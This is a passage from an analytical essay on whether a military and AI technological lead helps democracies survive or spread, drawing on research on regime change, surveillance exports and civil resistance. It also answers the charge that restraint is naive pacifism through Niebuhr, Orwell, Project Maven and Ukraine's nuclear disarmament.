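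A democracy that only wants to survive has to make conquest do an attacker more harm than good. Finland fought the Soviet Union twice between 1939 and 1944, the second time with German help. The Soviets had far more men, tanks and aircraft, and Finland lost about a tenth of its territory, but it kept its parliament and elections. A democracy with nuclear weapons is safer still, if Fearon is right that even a very large lead in AI would not let a rival disarm it.

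Protecting allies is harder, because the attacker has to believe that the protector will fight for someone else. Suppose an attacker expects to lose 100 if the protector intervenes and 10 if it does not, and, for simplicity, to gain 60 from seizing the ally in either case. If p is the chance of intervention, the attacker will not attack when 100p + 10(1 − p) is greater than 60, or when p is above about 56 per cent. Better weapons help. If they raised the attacker's losses from intervention to 200, a 27 per cent chance of intervention would be enough. But the protector can also raise p by signing treaties and stationing troops where an attacker would have to fight them. During the Cold War, the United States, Britain and France kept a small garrison in West Berlin. The Soviet and East German forces around the city could have overrun it quickly, but only by starting a war with NATO.

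International rules require the consent of other governments. A powerful country can offer them access to its market or threaten to withhold it, but in many organisations its vote counts the same as any other member's.

Spreading democracy to another country is hardest, because that country's own people have to run the elections, staff the courts and give up office when they lose. An outside power can remove a dictator, but it cannot do these things for them.

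### After a great power wins or collapses

Outside power has nevertheless helped to spread democracy, and the political scientist Seva Gunitsky has the most systematic evidence of this. Countries tend to become democratic in clusters, often within a few years of one another. In *From Shocks to Waves* (2014), Gunitsky traced these clusters to what he calls hegemonic shocks, the sudden rise or decline of a leading power. His book *Aftershocks* (2017) covers four such shocks.

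| Shock | What spread | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| First World War | Democracy, in more than a dozen new European states | Almost complete reversal |
| Great Depression | Fascism, as Germany recovered and the United States did not | Defeat in war |
| Second World War | Democracy in Western Europe, Japan and briefly South America; communism in Eastern Europe | Partial reversal of democracy; Moscow upheld communism by force |
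| Soviet collapse | Democracy in Eastern Europe and sub-Saharan Africa | Partial but lasting reversal in Africa |

A shock can change other countries' governments through coercion, inducement or imitation. The Soviet Union used coercion to impose communism on Eastern Europe after 1945, when victory had made occupation easier to carry out and to justify than at other times. Inducement works through trade, aid and diplomatic support, as when the United States used the Marshall Plan to draw Western Europe towards democracy and away from communism. Imitation occurs because foreigners can see in a crisis which system copes better. Democracy spread mainly by imitation after the First World War, when Washington made little effort to promote it in Europe. A great power's collapse has the opposite effects. When Soviet patronage ended, many African dictators lost the support that had kept them in office.

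Gunitsky tested the theory with statistics as well as case histories. He measured how power shifted among the leading states and found that those shifts predicted changes of regime elsewhere, even after allowing for conditions inside each country and the influence of its neighbours. This held for democracy, fascism and communism. In a working paper, *From the Spring of Nations to the Arab Spring* (2014), he points out that revolutions can also spread from country to country without any upheaval among the great powers, as they did in 1848 and 2011. He borrows the sociologist Max Weber's image of people in a street putting up umbrellas, which they may do because it has started to rain or because they see others doing it. In 1989, countries responded both to a common shock and to each other's example.

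Many of the new democracies did not last. Gunitsky calls this "democratic overstretch" and compares it to a stock-market bubble. For a short time, the pressure to hold elections is so strong that even countries with deep ethnic divisions, little wealth and no democratic experience hold them. Then the victorious power loses interest, and the coalition that overthrew the old ruler falls apart. Surviving autocrats learn to hold elections without losing them, and reformers encouraged by successes abroad discover that their own country was less ready.

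The Soviet case fits the theory least well. In a discussion of the book in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22* (Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues, 2019), Kyle Lascurettes pointed out that on Gunitsky's own measure the Soviet Union was stronger than the United States in the mid-1980s. Its steepest decline came between 1990 and 1992, after communist governments had fallen in Eastern Europe, so the change of regimes may have caused much of the loss of power. Gunitsky replied that he would accept Soviet domestic reforms as the cause of the shock, since its effects on other countries were much the same either way.

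Gunitsky measures power with the Composite Index of National Capability, which combines a country's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel output, energy use, military spending and military personnel. The index leaves out the quality of a country's technology, so the Soviet Union could outscore the United States despite lagging badly in computing. Gunitsky's evidence is therefore about size and victory, and a technical lead is relevant to it only if that lead increases a country's size or helps it win.

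Gunitsky's evidence is also about sudden change. If the United States kept its lead in AI at 12 to 24 months, as Anthropic proposes, there would be no shock and so, on this theory, no wave. The theory better supports those who fear an American collapse. In his reply to Hyde and colleagues, Gunitsky wrote that if China's gradual rise became sudden, perhaps through an economic crisis that discredited democracy, more countries would probably turn to centralised rule. Superintelligence might instead cause a shock that favours democracy, on the scale that Aschenbrenner and Amodei expect. But the democratic wave after 1991 partly receded, which is a reason to doubt Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991".

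### Democracy by force

Coercion is the mechanism that depends most directly on military superiority, and its record is poor. In *Forced to Be Free*, Monten and Downes (2013) examined 70 twentieth-century cases in which outsiders overthrew a country's government. They compared these countries with similar ones that had no intervention, according to their International Security policy brief, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*. On average, the countries with imposed governments became little more democratic than the others. Interventions by democracies did no better than those by autocracies, and interventions by the United States did no better than those by other democracies.

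Interveners had the least success in spreading democracy when they replaced a leader and left the rest of the political system alone. American-backed coups put the Shah in full control of Iran in 1953 and brought Augusto Pinochet to power in Chile in 1973, and both men ruled as dictators. A leader who owes his position to foreigners often has few supporters at home and good reason to avoid a free election. Interveners had better results when they built new institutions, but only in countries that were already fairly rich and socially homogeneous, or that had been democracies before. West Germany and Japan had industrial economies and little ethnic division. The countries easiest to invade tend to be poor, weak and divided, which makes them the least likely to become democratic afterwards.

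The average includes coups whose sponsors had no interest in democracy, so it is a poor guide to what a determined democratic occupier could do. But Monten and Downes also found that promoting democratic institutions, for example by sponsoring elections, was not enough without favourable conditions.

Gunitsky argues that studies of imposed regime change have paid too little attention to whether it follows a hegemonic shock. The occupations of Germany and Japan followed such a shock, but both countries also had favourable conditions, so these two successes cannot show whether the shock or the conditions explain the outcome. Events after 1989 offer a better comparison, because the same Soviet collapse affected Eastern Europe and sub-Saharan Africa. Democracy generally lasted better in Eastern Europe, which was richer. This suggests that shocks can start a transition, but domestic conditions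 do more to determine whether it lasts.

Failure can also leave a country worse off. Downes (2023), in *Catastrophic Success*, studied two centuries of regime changes and found that they made civil war more likely. Downes and O'Rourke, in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, found that imposing a new government damaged relations between the intervening country and its target more often than it improved them.

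### Afghanistan, 2001 to 2021

Few wars have been as technologically unequal as the American war in Afghanistan. In October 2001 the United States attacked the Taliban government, which had sheltered the leaders of al-Qaeda. Small teams of American special forces travelled with Afghan militias and directed aircraft to destroy Taliban positions with guided bombs. Kabul fell in about five weeks, and the Taliban gave up Kandahar, their last stronghold, in December.

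With its allies and the United Nations, Washington then helped Afghans write a constitution, hold elections, and set up ministries, courts and a new army. At the peak, around 2011, about 100,000 American troops were in the country with drones, helicopters and night-vision equipment. Their opponents relied mostly on rifles and home-made bombs and could not hold a city for long against American air power.

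The Taliban did not need to hold cities while the Americans were there. They could retreat into Pakistan, recruit fighters and wait. The government in Kabul depended on foreign donors for most of its spending, and many Afghans came to see it as corrupt. In the 2009 presidential election, investigators threw out roughly a million votes for the incumbent, Hamid Karzai, because of fraud. Fewer than two million people voted in the 2019 election, in a country of more than 30 million.

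In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw from Afghanistan. The Afghan air force had depended on foreign contractors to maintain its aircraft. As the contractors left in 2021, it could keep fewer and fewer aircraft flying. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August 2021, before the last American troops had gone, and soon barred girls from secondary school.

With superior technology, the United States removed the Taliban government in two months and kept it out of Kabul for almost 20 years. While American forces stayed, millions of girls went to school and Afghan journalists could criticize their rulers, so American power did protect some democratic values. But it did not create a state that enough Afghans would fight for after those forces left.

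Defenders of the war can reply that the United States gave up too early. South Korea took more than three decades after its own war to hold a free presidential election, and American troops protected it throughout. But South Korea's government could collect taxes, and its economy grew quickly. Predictions made before a war also have to account for the intervener's patience. In a passage in Washington Monthly's *Regime Change Doesn’t Work* (2011), Downes warned that interveners usually know little about the target country's politics and often lack the will to stay indefinitely in the face of violence, which encourages their opponents to hold out. Better weapons would not have given the United States that knowledge or will.

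### Who writes the rules

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, argues in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) that the United States must lead in AI to write the rules for its use. Otherwise, he fears, a "creeping tide of techno-authoritarianism" will undermine freedom around the world. Siddarth (2023), in *Reimagining Democracy's Defense*, agrees that the United States is well placed to win the contest Scharre describes. But she objects that he calls for democracies to offer a positive programme for governing AI without supplying one. A lead in AI would not by itself provide that programme, which she wants to cover the concentration of the industry in a few companies, the effect of AI on jobs, and how the public can take part in decisions.

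A technological lead might seem to matter most in technical standards, because whoever designs a network decides what it makes easy. DFRLab's *China’s bid to rewrite the internet’s DNA* (2025) warns that the country that writes the standards "decides whose values those networks embody". It describes China sending engineers, diplomats and lobbyists to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, while the United States is "barely present". ITIF's *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Regarding Technical Standard-Setting* (2023) blames the ITU's structure. Because its members are governments, authoritarian states can use it to promote harmful standards, for example on facial recognition, that would face more scrutiny in open engineering bodies.

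These complaints are mostly about attendance and votes. In December 2012, when American companies dominated the internet, 89 of the 144 governments with voting rights at an International Telecommunication Union (ITU) conference in Dubai signed a new telecommunications treaty over American objections. Supporters of the treaty appealed to every state's right to control its own networks, an idea popular well beyond the authoritarian countries. The United States refused to sign, so the treaty did not bind it. Its strength let it keep its own policy but did not win the others over. Ten years later, the American candidate for head of the ITU, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, won 139 of 172 votes against a Russian. America's technical position had not improved since 2012, but this time many governments liked its candidate, and Russia had just invaded Ukraine.

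The ITU did not adopt the best-known Chinese proposal, a design for a future internet protocol called "New IP" that Huawei brought to it in 2019. Critics believed New IP would build state control into the network. Mueller and Yoo (2023), in *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda*, are sceptical of the common view that Beijing is trying to replace the internet's liberal values with authoritarian ones. A technical lead counts for more in engineering bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, where companies can ignore a standard that does not work well. Even there, an engineer has to persuade other engineers, including those from rival countries.

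### Whether surveillance technology spreads authoritarian rule

China might spread its values by selling products even if it wins no votes on standards. Many people in Washington fear that governments that buy Chinese cameras and networks will come to govern more like China. But the governments that seek out this equipment may be ones that already want to control their citizens.

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues found clear signs of such demand. They collected 1,636 international deals for facial-recognition AI, mostly from company announcements. China had the most, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were the buyers in 44 per cent of China's deals and 24 per cent of America's. These governments were especially likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest, but not in the years just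 before it, which suggests that the unrest prompted them to buy. Mature democracies did not show this pattern.

Elections and media freedom also deteriorated in the autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese systems during unrest. Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that the systems caused this, because the purchases and the deterioration could both be part of a government's wider effort to tighten control. They found a similar though less certain decline where such governments had bought American systems. In another of their comparisons, one of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported a lot of Chinese AI during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. But with groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 11 per cent of the time.

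Carter and Carter (2025), in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, tried to measure how Huawei equipment affects digital repression. They studied 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. For each country that received a large enough project, they used data from countries of the same regime type that had received none to predict how much digital repression there would have been without Huawei. They fitted the prediction to the country's record before the project and treated any later gap between predicted and actual repression as the effect of the equipment.

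In autocracies, internet filtering, internet shutdowns and social media monitoring each rose by 20 to 25 per cent of the average difference between autocracies and democracies. Arrests for online posts rose by about 10 per cent of that difference. In democracies, the changes were tiny and went in both directions.

Two of their examples show how institutions could produce this contrast. In Uganda, Huawei engineers helped the police intercept the encrypted messages of opposition leader Bobi Wine and track his movements. Costa Rica is one of the largest recipients of Huawei equipment, but when its president quietly set up a unit to collect confidential personal data, prosecutors raided his offices and he had to disband it.

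Carter and Carter tested other explanations and found no such effect from the general growth of internet access, or from Chinese aid or arms sales. They note that their measures of repression are experts' ratings and that many Huawei contracts are secret. Another weakness is that a ruler might decide to crack down and buy the equipment at the same time. The method would then attribute to Huawei some repression that would have happened anyway. Carter and Carter control for recorded protests, but no data set records a ruler's intentions, and Beraja and colleagues' findings on unrest make this possibility hard to dismiss.

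There is evidence for both accounts. Autocrats seek out facial recognition when they face unrest, and Huawei's equipment probably helps them repress more than they otherwise would. But not every buyer wants the technology for repression. Carter and Carter found that Huawei's projects were no more likely to go to autocracies than to democracies, after allowing for population, income and Chinese aid. Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China’s Global Surveillance Exports*, found that countries with high crime rates or strategic importance to Beijing were more likely to adopt Chinese surveillance platforms.

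This mostly supports the scepticism of Yoo and Mueller, whom Ding quotes in ChinAI against Anthropic's two scenarios. They see the fear of Chinese networks as a mirror image of the earlier American belief that the internet would bring democracy wherever it went. The internet did not free China, Russia or Iran, and they expect that one built around state control would likewise not increase repression by governments that "have not already embraced authoritarianism". The Huawei data support this for established democracies, but weak democracies are less safe. Under President Edgar Lungu, Zambian security forces used Huawei's help to track and arrest journalists. Yoo and Mueller's point is also little comfort to people already living under an autocrat, since he may become better at repressing them.

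A longer American lead in frontier AI would do little about any of this. Huawei's equipment can be up to 30 per cent cheaper than its competitors', partly because of Chinese subsidies, and a state bank offers buyers loans on easy terms. Democracies could compete by financing alternatives, support the courts and journalists who monitor how governments use such systems, and stop their own companies from selling facial recognition to repressive governments.

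### Attraction and its limits

Karp and Zamiska would regard much of this as a reason to rely on hard power. But Nye's account supports Drezner's objection that they attack a caricature of soft power. Nye thought a country attracts others through its culture, its political values when it lives up to them, and foreign policies that others see as legitimate. He never claimed attraction could replace armies, and he used the phrase "smart power" for combining hard and soft power.

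The 1930s offer some support for Drezner's suggestion that a reputation for competence matters most. Germany never overtook the United States in overall power during that decade, as Lascurettes notes in the discussion by Hyde and colleagues. But many foreigners blamed the Depression on the American system and admired Germany's recovery, and fascist movements gained followers. The United States lost much of its appeal because its government seemed unable to manage the economy. The episode also shows that the wrong system can attract people for a while.

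Hard power can produce soft power, since winning a war can make a country's system attractive. American democracy gained imitators after 1918 partly because the United States had been on the winning side. An advocate of technological leadership could argue that success in AI would impress people in the same way. It might, but foreigners would probably judge the American system by what it did for ordinary Americans as well as by the quality of its weapons.

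Attraction has a more serious limit, which is that the people who feel it may have no power to act on it. Dissidents in Eastern Europe had demanded reform long before 1989. As Gunitsky explains, they could achieve little until Moscow gave up its policy of using force to keep communist governments in place. (Whether American military spending helped to bring about that decision is a separate question.)

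Karp and Zamiska are right that attraction does not stop an invasion. In May 1940 the German army defeated the Netherlands in five days and ended its democracy, although most Dutch people still believed in it. Allied victory restored it in 1945, along with democracy in Belgium and France. In their brief for International Security, Downes and Monten explain that these cases reveal little about whether outsiders can create a democracy where none existed. But the cases do show that a democracy may need military power, its own or its allies', to survive. That power was enough to restore Dutch democracy because the Netherlands still had the parties, officials and voters to make it work.

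## The charge that restraint is naive pacifism

In May 1940 the Netherlands had democratic values but too little power to defend them. Advocates of technological superiority often call people who would hold back from building a weapon naive or pacifist, as if they had overlooked such cases. The charge supports step 5 of the argument, that restraint leaves democratic values undefended. But "restraint" covers several positions, and the charge is much fairer to some than to others.

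### Germany, Japan and the engineers at Google

Karp and Zamiska dismiss arguments about military technology as "theatrical debates" in point 5. DW quotes their demand that "the postwar neutering of Germany and Japan must be undone". They believe that German disarmament is seriously harming Europe, and that a "highly theatrical commitment to Japanese pacifism" could shift the balance of power in Asia.

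West Germany and Japan both rearmed in the 1950s. West Germany joined NATO in 1955 and had almost half a million soldiers in the 1980s. German forces shrank mostly after 1990, when the country had no obvious enemy. Japan's constitution renounces war, but the country has had armed forces since 1954, and in 2022 its government set out to raise defence spending to 2 per cent of GDP. Karp and Zamiska are right that both countries relied heavily on American protection. But International Intrigue's *Deep dive* points out that Japan is still the major power that Southeast Asians trust most, and that decades of pacifism may have helped build this trust.

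They begin their 22 points with a complaint about engineers, writing that Silicon Valley owes a "moral debt" to the United States and must help to defend it. According to The Indian Express' *Hard power, hollow pluralism*, their book accuses the big technology companies of acting as if they stood outside the country that made them. Collins (2026), in *The Brains of the Firm; or a lack thereof?*, accepts that there is a debt but thinks the companies owe it to the public, whose taxes paid for much of the research. Collins thinks they should repay it by releasing their tools to everyone, but this does not settle who should write the army's software.

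Google's employees faced this question over Project Maven. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 because drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch, and it wanted software to pick out vehicles, buildings and people. Google supplied some of that software. In the spring of 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in the business of war. They asked him to cancel the contract and promise that the company would never build warfare technology. About a dozen resigned. In June Google announced it would let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It kept working with the armed forces in other fields, such as cybersecurity, and in 2025 it dropped the ban on weapons.

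The employees refused to do a particular kind of work, but they did not ask the United States to disarm. Other companies continued working on Maven. In March 2026, The Indian Express reports, the Pentagon committed to making Palantir's Maven software a core military system. Karp and Zamiska could say this shows the protest was futile, but if the software exists anyway, the protest did little to endanger the country. It would have been dangerous only if the Pentagon had needed Google in particular, or if most of the engineers able to do the work had joined in.

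### Niebuhr and Orwell

A more serious complaint is that people who refuse to fight depend on others who will. Reinhold Niebuhr and George Orwell made the best-known versions of this complaint during the Second World War, and both had earlier opposed war.

Niebuhr, an American Protestant theologian, was a reluctant pacifist in the 1920s. He suspected that peace appealed to Americans because they already had what they wanted, and he worried that his own view was the "pacifism of the beast whose maw is crammed". McKeogh, in *Reinhold Niebuhr's Christian Realism/Christian Idealism*, traces his change of mind to the Great Depression, before Hitler became the main issue. The suffering of American workers convinced Niebuhr that justice sometimes requires force.

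Niebuhr set out his case in the essay *Why the Christian Church Is Not Pacifist* (1940). As the writer Nathan Schneider explains, Niebuhr argued that Christianity contains a law of love but also recognizes sin. People will remain selfish, so they need institutions with power behind them to stop the strong from exploiting the weak. In his view, a political programme that assumes otherwise makes surrender to tyranny more likely. Crisis Magazine's *Why the Church Is Not Pacifist* (1984) quotes his warning, from the book that contains the essay, that such perfectionism leaves democracies "weak and irresolute before a resolute and terrible foe".

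Niebuhr (1941) made the point about dependence most clearly in *Christian Faith and the World Crisis*, an article published that February, ten months before the United States entered the war. He allowed that a person may nobly choose to die rather than fight. But a government that submits to injustice gives up other people's lives as well. If Americans did not take on the task of defeating the Nazis, he wrote, their repentance and hope would be "luxuries in which we indulge while other men save us from an intolerable fate".

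Niebuhr aimed this charge at pacifism as a strategy for governments, not at every pacifist. McKeogh shows that he respected those who refused to fight on absolute grounds and who never claimed that their refusal would stop Hitler. He thought people who did fight needed to hear them, "lest we become callous to the horror of war".

Niebuhr's reasoning also fits badly with a demand for superiority. He believed that any dominant group or nation will be unjust, and that the main check on one nation's power is the power of others. That was a good reason to arm against Germany, but it is also a reason to worry about a democracy that nobody can check. *Niebuhr on the Ethical Use of Power* (Harper's, 2007) includes a later passage in which he criticized both Americans who would renounce power to keep their souls pure and those who were ready to excuse every use of it.

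Orwell made the charge more bluntly in *Pacifism and the War* (1942), an exchange in the American magazine Partisan Review with three pacifists, D. S. Savage, George Woodcock and Alex Comfort. "Pacifism is objectively pro-Fascist," he wrote, because anyone who hampers one side's war effort helps the other. He added that British pacifists were eating food that sailors had risked their lives to bring. He also argued that because pacifists could publish only where there was some freedom of speech, their propaganda weakened democracies but not dictatorships. Savage answered that fascism is not confined to one nation, and that Britain could become fascist too by curtailing its own people's liberties.

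Some pacifists did deserve Orwell's scorn. In his *London Letter* (spring 1942), he described how the *Adelphi*, a pacifist monthly, had taken at face value Germany's claim to be a socialist state fighting a plutocratic Britain.

In December 1944 Orwell withdrew part of the charge. In his column for the weekly Tribune, which Student Activism (2010) reprints, he called it dishonest to argue that only the objective effects of people's actions matter, not their feelings. "I have been guilty of saying this myself more than once," he admitted. He added that anyone who ignores motives will also be bad at predicting what people will do. If a German agent approached a pacifist who had access to military secrets, it would matter a great deal whether the pacifist secretly sympathized with the Nazis or only objected to killing.

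Orwell did not withdraw the claim that obstructing a war effort helps the enemy, and he still suspected some of the people who did it. Cusack, in *Totalitarian Pacifism*, quotes a May 1945 essay in which Orwell wrote that most pacifists were religious or humanitarian, but that a minority of intellectuals seemed to hate Western democracy. But he stopped inferring people's loyalties from the effects of their actions. The same correction applies to engineers who refuse military work. One who opposes all war will refuse the next military contract too, whereas one who distrusts automated targeting may be glad to work on air defence. A government that calls both of them pacifists may lose the second engineer's help.

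Later writers have often reused the charge, with mixed results. In 1984 Crisis Magazine used Niebuhr's essay to criticize "nuclear pacifists", who rejected nuclear weapons but not all war, and accused most of them of preferring surrender to the Soviet Union. It admired those who were willing to pay for stronger conventional forces instead. The Heritage Foundation's *Onward, Christian Pacifists* compared opponents of war with Saddam Hussein's Iraq to the clergy who had misjudged Hitler. But in September 2002, John Mearsheimer, Kenneth Waltz and 31 other scholars of international security had paid for an advertisement in the New York Times opposing that war. Mearsheimer and Waltz were leading theorists of power politics, not pacifists. The group argued that the United States could deter Iraq without invading. Comparing an opponent with the appeasers of the 1930s therefore requires evidence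 that the present danger is similar.

### The argument behind the insult

Without the insults, the charge is a reasonable argument. Suppose ten neighbouring countries have armies and nine of them disband theirs. The tenth can now get its way with a small force, so its choice decides what happens to all of them. If its ruler has no scruples, the restraint of the other nine has given him that power. And if one of the nine stays free, it is probably because some other armed country protects it.

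The argument holds only if some country would attack when it could do so with little loss, which is not always the case. South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them around 1990, and was not invaded, because none of its neighbours wanted to conquer it. But a government can be wrong about its neighbours, and rebuilding a weapon it has given up may take years.

The complaint about dependence is harder to judge. A person who accepts protection from soldiers and condemns them for providing it seems to be in an awkward position. But many who refused to fight still put themselves in danger. In Britain during the Second World War, conscientious objectors drove ambulances at the front, and several hundred volunteered for bomb disposal. This could not have defeated Germany, as Niebuhr would have pointed out, but they took risks that many of their critics did not.

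Even if the whole argument is right, it supports having enough strength, not superiority. In the example, the nine countries could have kept modest armies and promised to help one another.

### Ukraine after 1994

Ukraine is probably the strongest modern case for the charge. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, more than Britain, France and China had between them. In December 1994 Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, and the other three promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

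In *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993), Mearsheimer argued that Ukraine could not hold off Russia with conventional forces and that no Western country would guarantee its safety. In 2023 Bill Clinton said he felt a personal stake in Ukraine's fate because, as president, he had pressed it to give up its nuclear weapons. He said Ukrainians did not believe that Russia would have invaded a nuclear-armed Ukraine.

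Scholars dispute whether the weapons could have deterred Russia. Moscow kept the codes needed to launch them, and most of the missiles were designed to reach the United States. Ukraine had the engineers to build missiles but no plant to make new warheads or replace ageing parts. Mariana Budjeryn, a scholar of nuclear history, argues in *Inheriting the Bomb* that Ukraine could probably have gained control of the weapons in time, but that doing so would have caused it severe political and economic harm. Ukraine was a new state in an economic crisis, and it would have lost Western aid and recognition that it needed. Russia might also have attacked before Ukraine had a usable force. Steven Miller raised similar objections to Mearsheimer's argument in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs*.

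If Ukraine had survived this dangerous period, even an unreliable arsenal might have been enough. If a Russian leader valued control of Ukraine at 100 and the loss of Moscow at 10,000, any chance of retaliation above 1 per cent would make the expected loss greater than the gain. The threat is most believable against an attack that would end Ukraine's existence, such as the march on Kyiv in 2022, and less believable against a limited one. Russian soldiers without insignia took Crimea in 2014 almost without firing, and a Ukrainian president might not have risked the destruction of Kyiv to get it back. British and Russian nuclear weapons did not deter limited attacks by Argentina, which landed on the Falkland Islands in 1982, and by Ukraine, whose army entered Russia's Kursk region in 2024.

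Ukraine's case gives good support to the claim that giving up a deterrent can be dangerous, but much less to the claim that democracies need superiority. A nuclear-armed Ukraine would still have been far weaker than Russia, yet Mearsheimer argued that it could have deterred Russia anyway. Ukraine also didn't disarm out of pacifism. It kept its army and gave up its nuclear weapons as part of a bargain, which was weak because the other signatories promised to respect Ukraine's borders but not to fight for them.

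### Six positions that critics run together

People called pacifists can differ widely over armed defence. In *Christian Pacifism in the Era of Two World Wars*, the historian Ceadel distinguishes pacifism from "pacificism", the view that governments should work hard to prevent war but may sometimes have to fight. Debates about military technology need a few more distinctions.

| Position | What it involves | Does it allow armed defence? | How far the charge applies |
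|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute pacifism | Rejecting every war, even in self-defence | No | Strongly, if a government adopts it |
| Contingent pacifism | Rejecting nearly all real wars, because they kill too many innocent people or rest on false claims | Rarely | Partly, depending on the alternatives |
| Conscientious refusal | A person or company declines to take part in a war, weapon or project | Usually, by others | Weakly, unless refusal is very widespread |
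| Unilateral disarmament | A state gives up some or all of its weapons whatever its rivals do | Depends on what it keeps | Strongly, if it needed the weapons to deter an attack |
| Reciprocal restraint | A state holds back as long as its rival does | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Arms control | Rivals agree limits on particular weapons, usually with inspections | Yes | Hardly at all |

Conditional restraint is not naive pacifism, because the democracy builds the weapon if its rival does, so an unscrupulous rival gains nothing by refusing restraint. Restraint can also leave both sides heavily armed, as the New START treaty of 2010 did by allowing the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Aschenbrenner's worry about secret cheating is a serious objection, but it concerns how well each side can monitor the other and how fast it could respond. The other side's ruthlessness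 doesn't settle whether it would cheat, because even a ruthless government may keep an agreement if it expects to lose by breaking it.

The charge of pacifism is most mistaken when it is made against people who refuse one kind of military work on grounds of conscience, since most of them have no objection to their country having an army. Anthropic, for example, wants democracies to stay well ahead of China and sells its models to the American government, yet it got into a dispute with the Pentagon over the uses it would allow.

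The critics of superiority in the previous sections are not pacifists either. Drezner never proposes replacing an army with attraction, Ding counts the American military's skill with new technology as an advantage, and Fearon's doubts about a lead in AI rest on nuclear deterrence. Calling them naive about force does not answer their argument that extra force may not bring the extra safety its advocates expect.

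### What pacifists say for themselves

Richard Jackson, a peace researcher in New Zealand and himself a pacifist, also disputes the charge in *Pacifism: the anatomy of a subjugated knowledge* (2018). He takes "subjugated knowledge" from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who used it for ideas that experts treat as beneath serious discussion. Jackson argues that scholars of international relations treat pacifism this way, portraying it as a single absolute doctrine, calling it naive or dangerous, and seldom engaging with the research behind it. He says they are much less demanding about the belief that violence works.

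Jackson's account of how scholars have treated pacifism cannot show that pacifism is true, because a neglected idea can still be wrong. But his complaint about uneven standards is fair. Few people routinely call advocates of regime change by force naive, even though Downes and Monten found that such regime change has a poor record.

Martin Luther King, who had studied Niebuhr closely, argued in *Stride Toward Freedom* (1958) that Niebuhr misunderstood pacifism as a failure to resist evil. King argued that Gandhi had resisted evil as vigorously as any soldier, but without violence. Orwell had already scoffed at the example of Gandhi, writing that British officials in India found him useful and that despotic governments can put up with "moral force" indefinitely because they fear only physical force.

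The American political scientist Gene Sharp argued that nonviolent resistance does not depend on moral force, because every ruler needs the cooperation of officials, workers, police officers and soldiers, and loses power when enough of them withdraw it. In *Civilian-Based Defense* (1990), he proposed that countries prepare their whole population to refuse cooperation after an invasion. Civil servants would ignore the occupier's orders, railway workers would misdirect trains, teachers would refuse to teach its propaganda, and others would try to persuade its soldiers to disobey. An invader that foresaw this might decide that the country was not worth taking. Sharp was therefore proposing a form of deterrence that reduces what the attacker gains instead of increasing what it loses in battle.

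His examples included Norway and Czechoslovakia. In 1942 Vidkun Quisling, who headed Norway's government under German occupation, ordered teachers to join a Nazi organization. Most refused. The authorities arrested about a thousand and sent hundreds to forced labour in the Arctic, but the teachers held out and Quisling dropped the plan. This is some evidence against Orwell, although the occupation ended only when Allied armies defeated Germany. In 1968 Czechs and Slovaks met the Soviet invasion with strikes, secret radio broadcasts and arguments with the tank crews. It took Moscow eight months, but it removed the reformist leader, Alexander Dubček.

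Sharp was asking a lot of unarmed resistance. Suppose a country with no army is worth 100 to an invader, who has a 95 per cent chance of taking it and expects to lose only 10 in the attempt. To deter the attack, resistance has to reduce the country's value to the invader to below about 10.5 (0.95 × 10.5 ≈ 10), which means destroying nearly nine-tenths of what the invader hopes to gain. That might be possible if the invader wants taxes and skilled labour, but it is much harder if the aim is to take a harbour, a mine or land without its present inhabitants.

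For this reason civilian resistance looks more promising as an addition to an army. In January 1991, unarmed Lithuanians surrounded their parliament in Vilnius to protect it from Soviet troops. Fourteen people died, most of them at the television tower. The parliament then endorsed nonviolent resistance in case of occupation. Lithuania later joined NATO and built up its armed forces, but kept civil resistance in its defence plans.

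### The record of civil resistance

The best-known evidence that nonviolence can work comes from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), they compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Each campaign had at least 1,000 participants and a far-reaching aim, such as overthrowing a government, ending an occupation or seceding from a state. Chenoweth and Stephan counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its stated aim within about a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to the result. About 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, and 26 per cent of the violent ones.

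Chenoweth and Stephan explain the difference mainly by the number of people who take part. Far more people can join a strike or a boycott than a guerrilla army, because they need less training and usually face less risk. A larger and more varied movement is also more likely to include relatives and friends of the police and soldiers ordered to suppress it. When those forces hesitate or change sides, the government may fall. Serbia's security forces did little to protect Slobodan Milošević when crowds filled Belgrade in October 2000.

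Nonviolent campaigns have succeeded less often since 2010. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth found that fewer than 34 per cent of them had succeeded, compared with about 8 per cent of violent campaigns. Recent nonviolent movements were smaller on average, relied too heavily on street protests, and more often had a violent fringe. Governments had also learned from one another how to divide and outlast them.

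Other researchers have questioned the original comparison. People may choose nonviolence where a government is already weak and take up arms where it is brutal, so the difference in success rates may partly reflect the opponents they faced. Nonviolent movements crushed before they reached 1,000 people would also be missing from the data. But many such failures would have to be missing to explain the whole gap. The data include a little over 100 nonviolent campaigns, of which about 56 succeeded. To bring their success rate down to the violent campaigns' 26 per cent, Chenoweth and Stephan would have to have missed about 110 nonviolent failures and no violent ones.

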